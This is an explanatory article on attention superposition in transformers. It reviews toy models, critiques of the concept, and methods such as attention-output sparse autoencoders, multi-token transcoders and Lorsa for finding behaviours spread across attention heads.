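# Attention superposition: the claim that interpretability research has neglected how behaviours spread across attention heads

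## What attention superposition is and why Anthropic called it under-explored

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, spread single behaviours across several attention heads, the components that move information between the words of a text. This would let a transformer learn more distinct ways of moving information than it has heads, though with some interference between them. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that a person can understand. Much of the field's early success with language models came from studying heads one at a time, which would often be the wrong approach if attention superposition is common.

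Researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed the idea in 2023. A year later one of them, Chris Olah, listed it among five main obstacles to understanding neural networks and described those obstacles as relatively unexplored.

### How information moves in a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers exchange information only through it. Two kinds of layer alternate. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which consists of simple units called neurons, processes information within one position. Only attention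 layers carry information from one position to another, so a model must use attention to connect a pronoun with a name forty tokens back.

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of theirs. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream vector at position $j$. A head multiplies every such vector by a matrix $W_V$, takes a weighted average of the results, and multiplies that average by a second matrix $W_O$. Its output at position $i$ is therefore

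$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern. They sum to one over the current token and the tokens before it, and a large weight means that the head attends strongly to that token. The pattern comes from a separate calculation. Leaving aside a scaling factor and the mask that hides later tokens,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x)$$

where softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. A head thus has two halves, each with its own matrix product. The QK circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it copies from the attended token and what it writes. If a researcher records the attention pattern and holds it fixed, the rest of the head is a plain linear function, which makes the OV circuit much the easier half to analyse.

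The simplest behaviour a head can learn is a skip-trigram, a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", predict "mind". Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads make a characteristic mistake with such rules. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV circuit receives only the attended token, "keep", and not the current token, "in" or "at". Two heads could avoid this mistake if one attended to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at", so a model can benefit from dividing related work among heads.

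Models with at least two attention layers can learn a more powerful behaviour, in which an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, once "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, a later "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely.

### Superposition among neurons

The term "superposition" comes from work on neurons. A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input, and interpretability researchers call a direction in them a "feature" if it represents one interpretable property, such as the presence of Arabic script. A single neuron often doesn't match a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which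 a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The features interfere with one another, but this does little harm as long as few are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such features apart. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ while using only a few of them at a time:

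$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features on most inputs. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty keeps the number of active features small. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on eight billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096 features. Its typical feature was far easier to interpret than a typical neuron.

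They also found that a neuron can serve several purposes without superposition, which matters for the argument about heads. Suppose a model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and the data contain four mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model guesses between two tokens in every case, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though the model has no second neuron to spread them across.

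### One behaviour in many heads, many behaviours in one head

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Olah and Tom Henighan extended the idea of superposition from neurons to attention heads. They introduced the term "attentional feature" for a relationship between two tokens that corresponds to a linear combination of the heads attending from one to the other. Each attentional feature is one interpretable movement of information that one head or a combination of several may carry out. Attention superposition occurs when a model has more attentional features than heads and spreads single features over several heads.

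In the July 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah described how heads work when they each do a single job. A previous-token head turns a feature X into the feature "the previous token was X". An induction head's OV circuit turns X into "say X", while its QK circuit pairs a current token X with tokens that follow an earlier X. Attention superposition would mean that many behaviours as simple as these have no dedicated head.

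Writers on the subject often confuse attention superposition with a different claim, that a single head can be polysemantic, performing several unrelated behaviours, like the neuron that responds to citations and Korean. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) expect that, under the hypothesis, single "attention units", their name for attentional features, will spread over several heads and single heads will contain several units. But a head could contain several units even if no unit spread over several heads. A head commonly has 64 or 128 dimensions for carrying information, which is enough for several behaviours contained wholly within it. A layer of such heads would perform more behaviours than it has heads, without any two heads sharing a behaviour. A researcher could still understand that layer one head at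 a time, by sorting the contexts in which each head acts, but could not recover a behaviour spread over several heads by studying just one of them.

He and colleagues present two findings as one case for attention superposition, though neither establishes that a behaviour is spread across heads. The first is that successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also handle acronyms, copying and greater-than comparisons. These heads are polysemantic, meaning that each does several jobs, but other heads may or may not share those jobs. The second finding comes from an attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which failed for more than 90% of them. Superposition would produce that result, but so would polysemantic heads or heads whose single job is hard to put into words.

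There is less evidence for the spreading itself, but it is more direct. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature for questions beginning with "Which" that draws on three heads of one layer. He et al. built Lorsa, a replacement attention layer made of thousands of very simple heads, and found that about a quarter of the units it learned were spread over several of the original heads. That share depends on how Lorsa divides the layer. Taken at face value, it is large enough to matter, but it also implies that most units sit mainly in one head.

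### Olah's argument

Olah argued for treating this as a central problem in "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He wrote that a year earlier he would have named ordinary superposition as the field's first key open problem and the difficulty of scaling analysis to whole models as the second. Attention superposition might have followed as a "very tertiary challenge". Progress on sparse autoencoders had changed that order by July 2024. Anthropic had trained one that resolved 13 million features, and Olah now placed attention superposition among the five main remaining hurdles.

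His first reason is that the field may not have found the basic units of attention. Before SAEs, researchers who inspected neurons one by one overlooked most of what an MLP layer represents, and those who inspect heads one by one may be in the same position. Even induction heads, which seem fully explained, may be only the most visible part of a behaviour that continues in other heads. He and colleagues later reported something close to this in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They found a unit that performs induction only for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer. Both are induction heads, but neither contains all of the "you" behaviour.

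Olah's remaining reason concerns circuits, the chains of features through which a model produces an output. Every circuit that links one token to another passes through attention. If the attentional steps have no identifiable units, a researcher can describe the features at each position without being able to explain how one gave rise to another. More or better SAEs on the residual stream would not solve this, because they show what information a position holds but not which tokens it came from. Reading a single head's attention pattern is also unreliable. He and colleagues note that the pattern accounts for only part of a behaviour that several heads share, and that other behaviours in the same head distort it. Anthropic had similarly warned in May 2023 that circuits in superposition "can appear misleading when only partially interpreted".

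The argument is strong on what would follow if attention superposition were widespread, but weaker on how widespread it is. Olah offered the list as a personal perspective, in a series that asks readers to treat its contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. He also tied the new ranking to progress on ordinary superposition, so attention superposition moved up partly because researchers had made progress on the problem above it. He was hopeful about all five hurdles. He called them "relatively unexplored problems", thought easy early results were at least plausible, and expected that researchers could work on them in parallel, since none blocked the others as ordinary superposition had.

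In the January 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team named attention superposition as one of its three areas of focus for the coming months and described a new toy experiment on it. The team was also trying to imitate an attention layer with a wider, sparser one, but this work was in its "very early stages" and the team did not yet know how best to impose the sparsity. In July the team returned to the skip-trigram tables of its 2021 paper, partly because they might help with attention superposition, but had trouble reproducing them reliably in one-layer models. In the best runs, between 25% and 75% of the entries were interpretable, and small details of training could spoil the result.

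### How far the word "neglected" fits

Interpretability researchers had not neglected attention itself. If anything, they under-studied MLP layers in 2021 and 2022. When Elhage and colleagues began reverse-engineering language models in 2021, they studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". They called the omission a major weakness, since MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Over the next few years, other researchers identified several kinds of attention head, including name mover heads, copy suppression heads and successor heads.

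Nearly all of that work treated the head as the unit of analysis, although the 2021 paper already contained hints that this could be a problem. Elhage and colleagues observed that a head might show no weight for a task because another head attends to the same token and performs the task instead. They also noted that heads are "large", with one attention pattern and dozens of dimensions for copying, which makes them poorly suited to small tasks such as checking whether a text is in the first or third person.

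The balance shifted in 2023, when dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, was applied first to MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues explained that a one-layer model with attention alone can be analysed by rewriting its equations, but that adding an MLP layer makes it necessary to decompose hidden activations. Other groups applied dictionary learning to the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues discussed attention heads at the end of their paper, in a paragraph on future work headed "Attentional Superposition?". They knew of no clear example, and said only that the problem "may become a future bottleneck".

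Few researchers outside Anthropic had worked on attention superposition. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how language models recall facts, raised the question of whether heads are the right unit of study. It noted that many heads seem to do the same thing on some kinds of text, and left the search for real examples of superposition to future work. The January 2024 update pointed to two further discussions, one by Larson and one by Greenspan and Wynroe.

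Anthropic researchers Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrote that their recent papers had made significant progress on MLP computation, and that a way of explaining attention patterns filled "a major missing piece in our methodology". They were describing a gap in their own methods, which is a milder criticism than saying the field spent too long on MLP layers. The record supports a narrower claim of neglect. By mid-2024 researchers had a long literature on heads and a fast-growing one on superposition, but very little on superposition across heads.

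Researchers disagree about whether the effect should be called superposition, and in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) the team wrote that it was no longer certain about its own first example. Researchers also disagree about whether SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers are enough to deal with the effect, and whether it is harder to account for how heads share work or to explain why they attend where they do.

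## Do toy models show real superposition across heads?

The first evidence for attention superposition came from toy models, transformers so small that researchers can choose every rule in the training data and then check which heads implement it. A later toy model, from January 2024, is stronger evidence of superposition than the first, but it omits the half of a head that determines where the head attends.

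### Rules that one head cannot combine

For the experiment that Anthropic described in May 2023, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. They chose sets of rules that they called "OV-incoherent". In such a set, several different current tokens attend back to the same earlier token, and the right prediction depends on which token is current. Two rules are enough to show the difficulty, with numbers standing for tokens:

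- if [0] appeared earlier and the current token is [1], predict [4];
- if [0] appeared earlier and the current token is [2], predict [5].

This is the same problem as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", because a head that attends fully to [0] must produce the same output in both cases. That output adds to the model's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. If the head adds 10 to the logit of [4] whenever it attends to [0], it predicts [4] after [2] as well as after [1]. If it adds 10 to both [4] and [5], each gets a probability of about one half, whether the current token is [1] or [2].

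The team gave its models more of these incompatible rules than heads. In the published example, every rule used at least two heads. The team interpreted this as superposition, though it did not yet understand the algorithm. Diagrams of what each head read and wrote were simple for a few rules but soon became too complex to follow as the number of rules grew.

### Two heads that cancel

Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out an algorithm by studying a simpler model with two heads. Anthropic reported in July 2023 that two heads are enough to model a large number of OV-incoherent rules with zero loss. One head, called the promoting head here, always attends to the current token and raises the logit of the token that would complete the rule. The other, the cancelling head, attends to [0] if [0] is present and writes nothing. If [0] is absent, it attends to the current token and writes the exact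 negative of the promoting head's output. For example, if the promoting head adds 10 to the logit, the two heads together add 10 when [0] is present and 0 when it is absent.

| Sequence | Promoting head | Cancelling head attends to | Cancelling head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0] … [1] | +10 to [4] | [0] | nothing | +10 to [4] |
| [0] … [2] | +10 to [5] | [0] | nothing | +10 to [5] |
| [1], no [0] before it | +10 to [4] | [1] | −10 to [4] | 0 |
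| [2], no [0] before it | +10 to [5] | [2] | −10 to [5] | 0 |

If the vocabulary has six tokens and all other logits are zero, a logit of 10 gives the right token a probability above 99.9%. When [0] is absent, every token gets a probability of one sixth, which is also correct because the next token is then random. The cancelling head can work as a switch because its attention weights must sum to one, so any attention it gives to [0] reduces its attention to the current token.

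A third rule, "[0] … [3], predict [6]", would need one more entry in each head's OV circuit but no more heads. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of how overloaded the heads are. The task has two parts, and the model has a head for each. One head proposes a token, and the other withdraws the proposal unless [0] is present. After working this out, the team wrote that it "no longer feel[s] certain" that attention head superposition was the best name for its example, at least in the strict sense in which features are directions in activation space.

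It did not withdraw everything. In practice, trained models do not separate the two jobs this cleanly, and their heads divide the rules between them. The May warning against studying heads in isolation also still holds under either description. A researcher who looked only at the promoting head would wrongly conclude that the model predicts [4] after every [1].

### A second task and a sceptical reply

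Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, looked for a different reason why heads might share work. In their task the current token is always [0], so the model must work out the answer from the earlier tokens. Each sequence contains two "signal" tokens from [1] to [4], possibly the same one twice, among noise tokens. The model has to identify which of the ten unordered pairs is present, and each pair has its own answer. A head that attends only to [3] gets no information from the other signal token, although the answer depends on both.

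A model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Each head learned a strict ranking of the signal tokens and attended to the highest-ranked one in the sequence. One head's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1 and the other's was the reverse, 1, 4, 3, 2, so together they always attended to both signal tokens.

The orders also let the heads rule out answers. Suppose the sequence contains [3] and [4]. The head that ranks [2] first attends to [3], which it does only when [2] is absent, so it can promote the pairs (1,3), (3,3) and (3,4) and leave out (2,3). The other head attends to [4], which it does only when [1] is absent, and promotes (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). The pair (3,4) is the only one that both heads promote.

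Greenspan and Wynroe presented this as computation in superposition. They also reported, with some surprise, that a single head can solve the task if it has at least four dimensions, which is enough to keep the four signal tokens apart. Each head in their main example had five dimensions.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, described the simpler solution in a comment on Greenspan and Wynroe's post. One head attends equally to all signal tokens. Each signal token adds 2 to the score of every mixed pair that contains it and 3 to the pair that repeats it. For [3] and [4], the pair (3,4) scores 4, (3,3) and (4,4) score 3 each, and no other pair scores more than 2. For a repeated [3], the pair (3,3) scores 6 and the other pairs containing a 3 score 4. The correct pair always scores highest, so the head needs no order of preference.

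Chan's larger objection was to the word "superposition". A model is in superposition when it has more sparse features than dimensions or components, so that no linear transformation can recover them all. A model may also spread one thing over several components for error correction or efficiency, but this doesn't involve a shortage of dimensions or components, and linear algebra can generally deal with it. By this standard, Anthropic's two-head model was carrying out "a natural task decomposition that they didn't think of".

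Chan suspected that the mistake came from treating a one-layer attention model as a list of skip-trigrams. Tokens compete for a head's attention, so adding one token changes what the head takes from the others, and a list of separate rules can't capture that. Counting skip-trigrams will therefore turn up more "circuits" than heads even in tasks that the heads can handle easily. Chan warned more generally that when a behaviour seems to run across several components, the researcher may not have understood the algorithm yet.

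*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) gives a parallel example with neurons. A small network can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)² and (x − y)², whose difference is 4xy. Its neurons respond to mixtures of x and y, so they look polysemantic even though the network has four neurons for only two features. Anthropic's promoting and cancelling heads likewise produce their answer by subtraction.

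One of the post's two authors conceded most of this, including that polysemanticity, distributed representation and interference are not sufficient for "true" superposition, but defended two observations. The first was that two heads with one dimension each could still solve the task perfectly, although Chan's solution is impossible at that size. This is a better candidate for compression, though the scarce resource may be dimensions inside each head rather than heads. The second was that the two-head model learned the reversed orders even when its heads had enough dimensions for the simple solution. This supports Chan's case more than the authors', because training divided the task between the heads even though either could have done all of it. A shared behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model has run out of heads.

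Researchers have had the same problem with neurons. One toy model appeared to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this result to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and the result disappeared without the mixing.

### Five features in two heads

In the toy model that Anthropic published in January 2024, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly avoided the problem of how to count by building the features in themselves. They defined five attentional features, each with its own fixed, random OV matrix $W^k$. For every sample they generated a random residual stream $x$ and a random attention pattern $A^k$ for each feature. The OV matrices and the patterns were both highly sparse, which means that most of their entries were zero. The correct output at position $i$ was

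$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{5}\sum_j A^k_{ij}\, W^k x_j\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The model had to reproduce this output with two heads, and all it could learn was a table $M$ of mixing weights, with two rows and five columns. Head $h$ used the pattern $\sum_k M_{hk}A^k$ and the OV matrix $\sum_k M_{hk}W^k$. Write $m_k$ for column $k$ of the table, the two numbers that give feature $k$'s share in each head. Multiplying out the sums shows that the two heads together compute, before the ReLU,

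$$\sum_{k,l}\,(m_k\cdot m_l)\sum_j A^k_{ij}\, W^l x_j$$

The model needs the terms with $k = l$, in which each feature's pattern moves that feature's own information. The other terms are interference, in which one feature's pattern moves another feature's information. Two features avoid interfering with each other only if their vectors $m_k$ and $m_l$ are at right angles. Since each vector has two entries, at most two features can be free of interference with each other, so a model that represents all five must have some interference.

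The team plotted the five vectors as points and found a geometry "strongly reminiscent" of an earlier Anthropic toy model, in which there were more features than dimensions and the features often formed regular polyhedra. The signs of superposition tended to disappear when the OV matrices were dense rather than sparse. Judging from the formula, this is because a dense $W^l$ spreads the error over the whole output, whereas if most entries of $W^l$ are zero, the misdirected information is mostly zero too and does little damage.

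This is the best toy evidence for attention superposition because it meets Chan's definition. The five features are independent by construction, the model has only two heads for them, and there is no hidden two-part algorithm like the one that explained the 2023 result.

The experiment's main weakness is that the model received the attention patterns as inputs. It had no QK circuit and could add and subtract whole patterns freely, whereas softmax limits a real head to positive weights that sum to one. The experiment shows that sharing heads helps when patterns combine in this way, but not whether a real head could produce the combined patterns. It also can't show that language models contain attentional features this sparse, since the experimenters chose the sparsity. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a trained language model, using a method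 that mixes attention patterns as the toy model does.

### Moving each rule into its own head

Mathwin and colleagues tried to undo the sharing. In *Gated Attention Blocks*, they trained a one-layer model with four heads on five OV-incoherent rules. To find where each rule was stored, they zeroed the outputs of the other heads in every combination and checked whether the model still ranked the right token first. Four of the rules were each stored in a single head, while the fifth depended on all four heads.

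They then trained a replacement layer with eight heads to reproduce the outputs of the original. In the new layer, each head's attention weight between two positions passes through a gate:

$$G^h_{ij} = \mathrm{clamp}\big(q^h_i\, k^h_j,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

Here $q^h_i$ and $k^h_j$ are single numbers that head $h$ computes from the residual stream at the current position and the earlier one. The clamp sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and the result multiplies the attention weight. A head can therefore attend to [0] from [1] while its gate from [2] stays shut, which removes the original confusion. The training loss penalises open gates as well as reconstruction error. For any pair of positions, the penalty is larger for several half-open gates than for one fully open gate, which discourages heads from sharing a connection.

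In the rebuilt layer, each of the five rules sat in one head. The method also worked on a two-head model with three rules and a three-head model with four.

These results do not show that the gates or the penalty caused the rules to separate. Mathwin and colleagues did not systematically compare their layer with an ordinary layer that also had eight heads, or with a gated layer trained without the penalty. Eight ordinary heads might have separated five rules without either. They also did not investigate how the original model spread the fifth rule over four heads. A shortage of heads need not explain the spread, since Anthropic's algorithm handles many such rules with two heads.

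The test for where a rule sits is also more lenient than it looks, because it covers only sequences in which the rule applies. Anthropic's promoting head would pass it for both example rules, since the cancelling head writes nothing when [0] is present. But without the cancelling head, the model would be wrong every time [0] was absent. A head can therefore pass the test while relying on another head in the way that makes studying a single head misleading.

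The penalty acts only on heads in the same layer that connect the same two positions, so it may not affect the heads in Greenspan and Wynroe's model, which usually attend to different tokens. A reader of the post raised a harder case, in which each of three tasks requires copying more information than one head can carry. Heads 1 and 2 could share the first task, heads 2 and 3 the second, and heads 3 and 1 the third. Using six heads, with a separate pair for each task, would be easier to interpret, but the penalty does not favour this arrangement because both open two gates per task.

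Mathwin and colleagues knew the five rules in advance, so they could provide enough heads and check where each rule ended up. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so a researcher who rebuilt one of its attention layers this way would have to guess how many heads to allow, and could get a tidy layer that matches the original's outputs through a different mechanism. The toy models also had no MLP layers and no information about token positions.

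## Are sparse autoencoders on attention outputs enough?

Sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers are good at showing what a layer writes at each token position. They reveal less about what each head contributes, and they can't explain why heads attend where they do. Two alternatives, Anthropic's multi-token transcoder (MTC) and Lorsa, model how information moves between tokens. Results from both suggest that many behaviours involve several heads, but they don't suggest that models spread behaviours out because they have too few heads.

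### One dictionary for all heads

The best evidence that existing tools carry over to attention comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues. They trained SAEs on the heads' weighted averages, taken just before each head's matrix $W_O$ acts. For head $h$ at position $i$, this is

$$z^h_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W^h_V\, x_j$$

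They concatenated these vectors for all heads in a layer and trained one SAE to reconstruct the result. With a separate SAE for each head, a feature that depends on three heads would have appeared, at best, as three separate features.

The joined vector has one block of numbers per head, so each feature's direction $d$ in the dictionary also has one block $d_h$ per head. To estimate how much of a feature belongs to head $k$, Kissane and colleagues compared the lengths of the blocks:

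$$\text{share of head } k = \frac{\lVert d_k\rVert}{\sum_h \lVert d_h\rVert}$$

One dominant block suggests that a single head writes the feature, while several large blocks suggest that multiple heads share it. The group's earlier post, *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, called this a promising way to investigate superposition across heads but explored it only briefly.

A second method, direct feature attribution, traces a feature back to particular tokens. Leaving out a constant, an SAE computes a feature's strength as the dot product of the joined vector with an encoder vector $w$, and then sets negative results to zero. The dot product is a plain sum, so it splits by head and by source token:

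$$f_i = \sum_h w_h^T z^h_i = \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, w_h^T W^h_V\, x_j$$

Each term is the contribution that token $j$ makes through head $h$. The method takes the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ as given, so it shows which tokens a feature came from but not why the heads attended to them.

### What the features showed in GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE for every layer of GPT-2 Small, one for a single layer of Gemma-2B and one for a single layer of a two-layer model. Two of the researchers inspected 30 random features from each SAE, excluding those that almost never fire. They judged an average of 80% of the GPT-2 Small features interpretable, ranging from 60% to 97% across layers, compared with 83% for the two-layer model and 66% for Gemma-2B. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for Gemma-2B runs from 47% to 83%, so the results are weak evidence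 of how well the method works in larger models.

They also surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, Krzyzanowski examined the ten features with the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the team concluded that about 90% of heads perform at least two different tasks. He et al. later wrongly cited the survey as a failure to interpret more than 90% of the heads. The team had interpreted the heads' features, and used those interpretations to conclude that most heads are polysemantic.

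One of these heads, in layer 10, appeared both to copy digits from earlier in a text and to complete web addresses. The team checked this without SAEs by removing each head in the layer in turn, and removing this one hurt performance most on both tasks. But the survey can't measure attention superposition, because the team selected the features that depend most on a single head.

The SAEs also helped explain why GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5. The features suggested that one head acts mainly when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage, while one matching token is enough for the other. When the team altered real examples so that only one token matched, the first head's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05. The second head's average was still 0.43.

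The main circuit finding concerned how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary reached the shop, John handed the milk to". Earlier researchers had worked out which heads lead the model to answer "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on a "positional signal" that steers later heads away from the repeated name. Nobody knew what this signal encoded. Kissane and colleagues removed the features of layer 5 one at a time and found three that clearly affected the choice of name. All three concern whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and".

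They tested this idea without SAEs. At the second "John", they replaced the outputs of the layers that contain induction heads with outputs from altered prompts. Prompts with different names and added filler text, but the same order relative to "and", preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name. Prompts that only changed "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. This is strong evidence that attention-output SAEs can help researchers find facts about a circuit that they missed when studying whole heads.

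### Multi-token transcoders

Anthropic's team also trained attention-output SAEs and found their features broadly interpretable. Jermyn and colleagues added these features to attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another to produce a particular output. The graphs improved less than the team had hoped, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

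The team also complained that the heads that contribute to an attention-output feature vary from prompt to prompt. The shares that Kissane and colleagues computed are fixed, but they describe the feature's direction rather than what happened on a given text. The team's other complaint was that the feature has an activation only at the token that receives the information, so a researcher can't see directly when the sending token has the matching property.

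The MTC addresses both complaints. It takes the residual stream at every position as input and predicts the output of the attention layer in three steps:

1. At each source token $j$, an encoder computes the strength $f_k(x_j)$ of each feature $k$, much as an SAE does.
2. Each feature moves to later tokens by its own attention pattern, a weighted mix of the patterns of the original heads.
3. At the receiving token $i$, a decoder adds the feature's direction $d_k$ to the output in proportion to the strength that arrived.

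With $m_{kh}$ for the weight, or "loading", of head $h$ in feature $k$, the prediction is

$$\hat y_i = b + \sum_k d_k \sum_j \Big(\sum_h m_{kh} A^h_{ij}\Big) f_k(x_j)$$

The loadings are the same on every prompt and combine attention patterns in the same way as the January 2024 toy model. The team therefore treated the MTC's performance as an indirect test of attention superposition. The MTC can also use a pattern in which each token attends only to itself, which lets it represent computation that doesn't move information between tokens.

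Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and often several of these features had almost identical loadings.

The team then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, it usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features as the full MTC. Its features also looked worse, and far more of them connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

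However, the single-head MTC is a special case of the full one, with all but one of each feature's loadings set to zero. Given adequate training, the full version should therefore fit at least as well on any model, with or without attention superposition. It adds only one number per head to each feature, but loadings can be negative, so an MTC can subtract one head's pattern from another's and produce a pattern that no head has. Many features did attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and the team was unsure why.

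Heads with overlapping functions could also produce a gap. The two induction heads in GPT-2 Small often attend to the same token, but their attention strength varies differently with the length of the match. A feature that mixes their patterns could model their combined effect better than a feature tied to either head. A researcher can still describe each head's function separately, though, and the overlap doesn't require a shortage of heads.

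Jermyn and colleagues don't report running the same comparison on a model built so that its heads share no behaviours, which would show how much of the gap comes from flexibility alone. The poorer quality of the single-head features is better evidence than the error, but polysemantic heads could explain that too. A feature tied to one polysemantic head includes attention the head uses for other behaviours, and adding a second head could cancel some of it. The result supports about as much as the team claimed, a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

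A related experiment tested whether information and its movement should be identified together. The team trained an ordinary SAE, which had no access to attention, and used its features in a single-head MTC. In most settings, this combination performed either no better or substantially worse than a single-head MTC that learned its own features, and the SAE's features were much harder to interpret. This suggests that researchers should jointly identify what moves and where it moves, which an SAE trained at one position can't do.

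### One dictionary for two layers

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features that span several layers. They trained SAEs on heads' value vectors, the products $W_V x_j$ that heads compute from each token before attention mixes them. They trained one SAE on layer 4 of the 18-layer model, one on layer 10, and one on both layers. The team chose these layers because they had the clearest induction heads. At equal error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined.

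The team saw this as significant evidence that attention representations cross layers. But value vectors contain no attention patterns, and the residual stream can carry a feature such as "this token is a surname" from layer 4 to layer 10. Both layers' value vectors may then contain that feature. Two separate SAEs would count it twice and a joint SAE once, so the joint total would be half as large if all features behaved this way. The experiment therefore shows that the layers have similar information available to move, but not that their heads work together to move it.

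### Lorsa and the replacement layer

An MTC can only mix patterns that the original heads produce. A more ambitious approach is to replace the whole attention layer with a new one made of many simple heads, each with a pattern of its own. Anthropic tried this first. Its team trained a wide attention layer to imitate an original layer and added a penalty for each head,

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

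where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to grow with the number of dimensions that the matrix uses.

The penalty should separate unrelated rules into different heads but keep a single complex behaviour in one head. Suppose $\beta = 3/4$ and each dimension adds 1 to a norm. The penalty for four unrelated skip-trigrams is $(4\times4)^{3/4} = 8$ in one head but only 4 if they are split among four heads. For an induction behaviour with four QK dimensions and four OV dimensions, the penalty is also 8 in one head. Splitting the copying among four heads would raise it to $4\times(4\times1)^{3/4}$, or about 11.3, because every head would still need the whole QK circuit.

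Jermyn and colleagues found some replacement heads that implemented skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The layer was hard to scale, and they had no clear measure for choosing among its many possible designs. They concluded that the approach could probably work, but not easily.

Lorsa, which He and colleagues developed at Fudan University, makes such a layer trainable by simplifying it. Each Lorsa head reads one number from each token and writes in one direction, so its OV circuit has a single dimension. The strength of head $h$ at position $i$ is

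$$s^h_i = \sum_j B^h_{ij}\,(w^h_v \cdot x_j)$$

where $B^h$ is the attention pattern that the head has learned and $w^h_v$ is the direction it reads. At each token, only the $K$ heads with the greatest strengths contribute to the output. Training minimises the difference between this output and that of the original layer.

He et al. could not simplify the QK side in the same way, because reconstruction became much worse when they gave Lorsa's QK circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads had. Instead, they kept the full size and saved parameters by letting groups of Lorsa heads share a QK circuit, and therefore an attention pattern.

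| Per attention layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Lorsa heads sharing each QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

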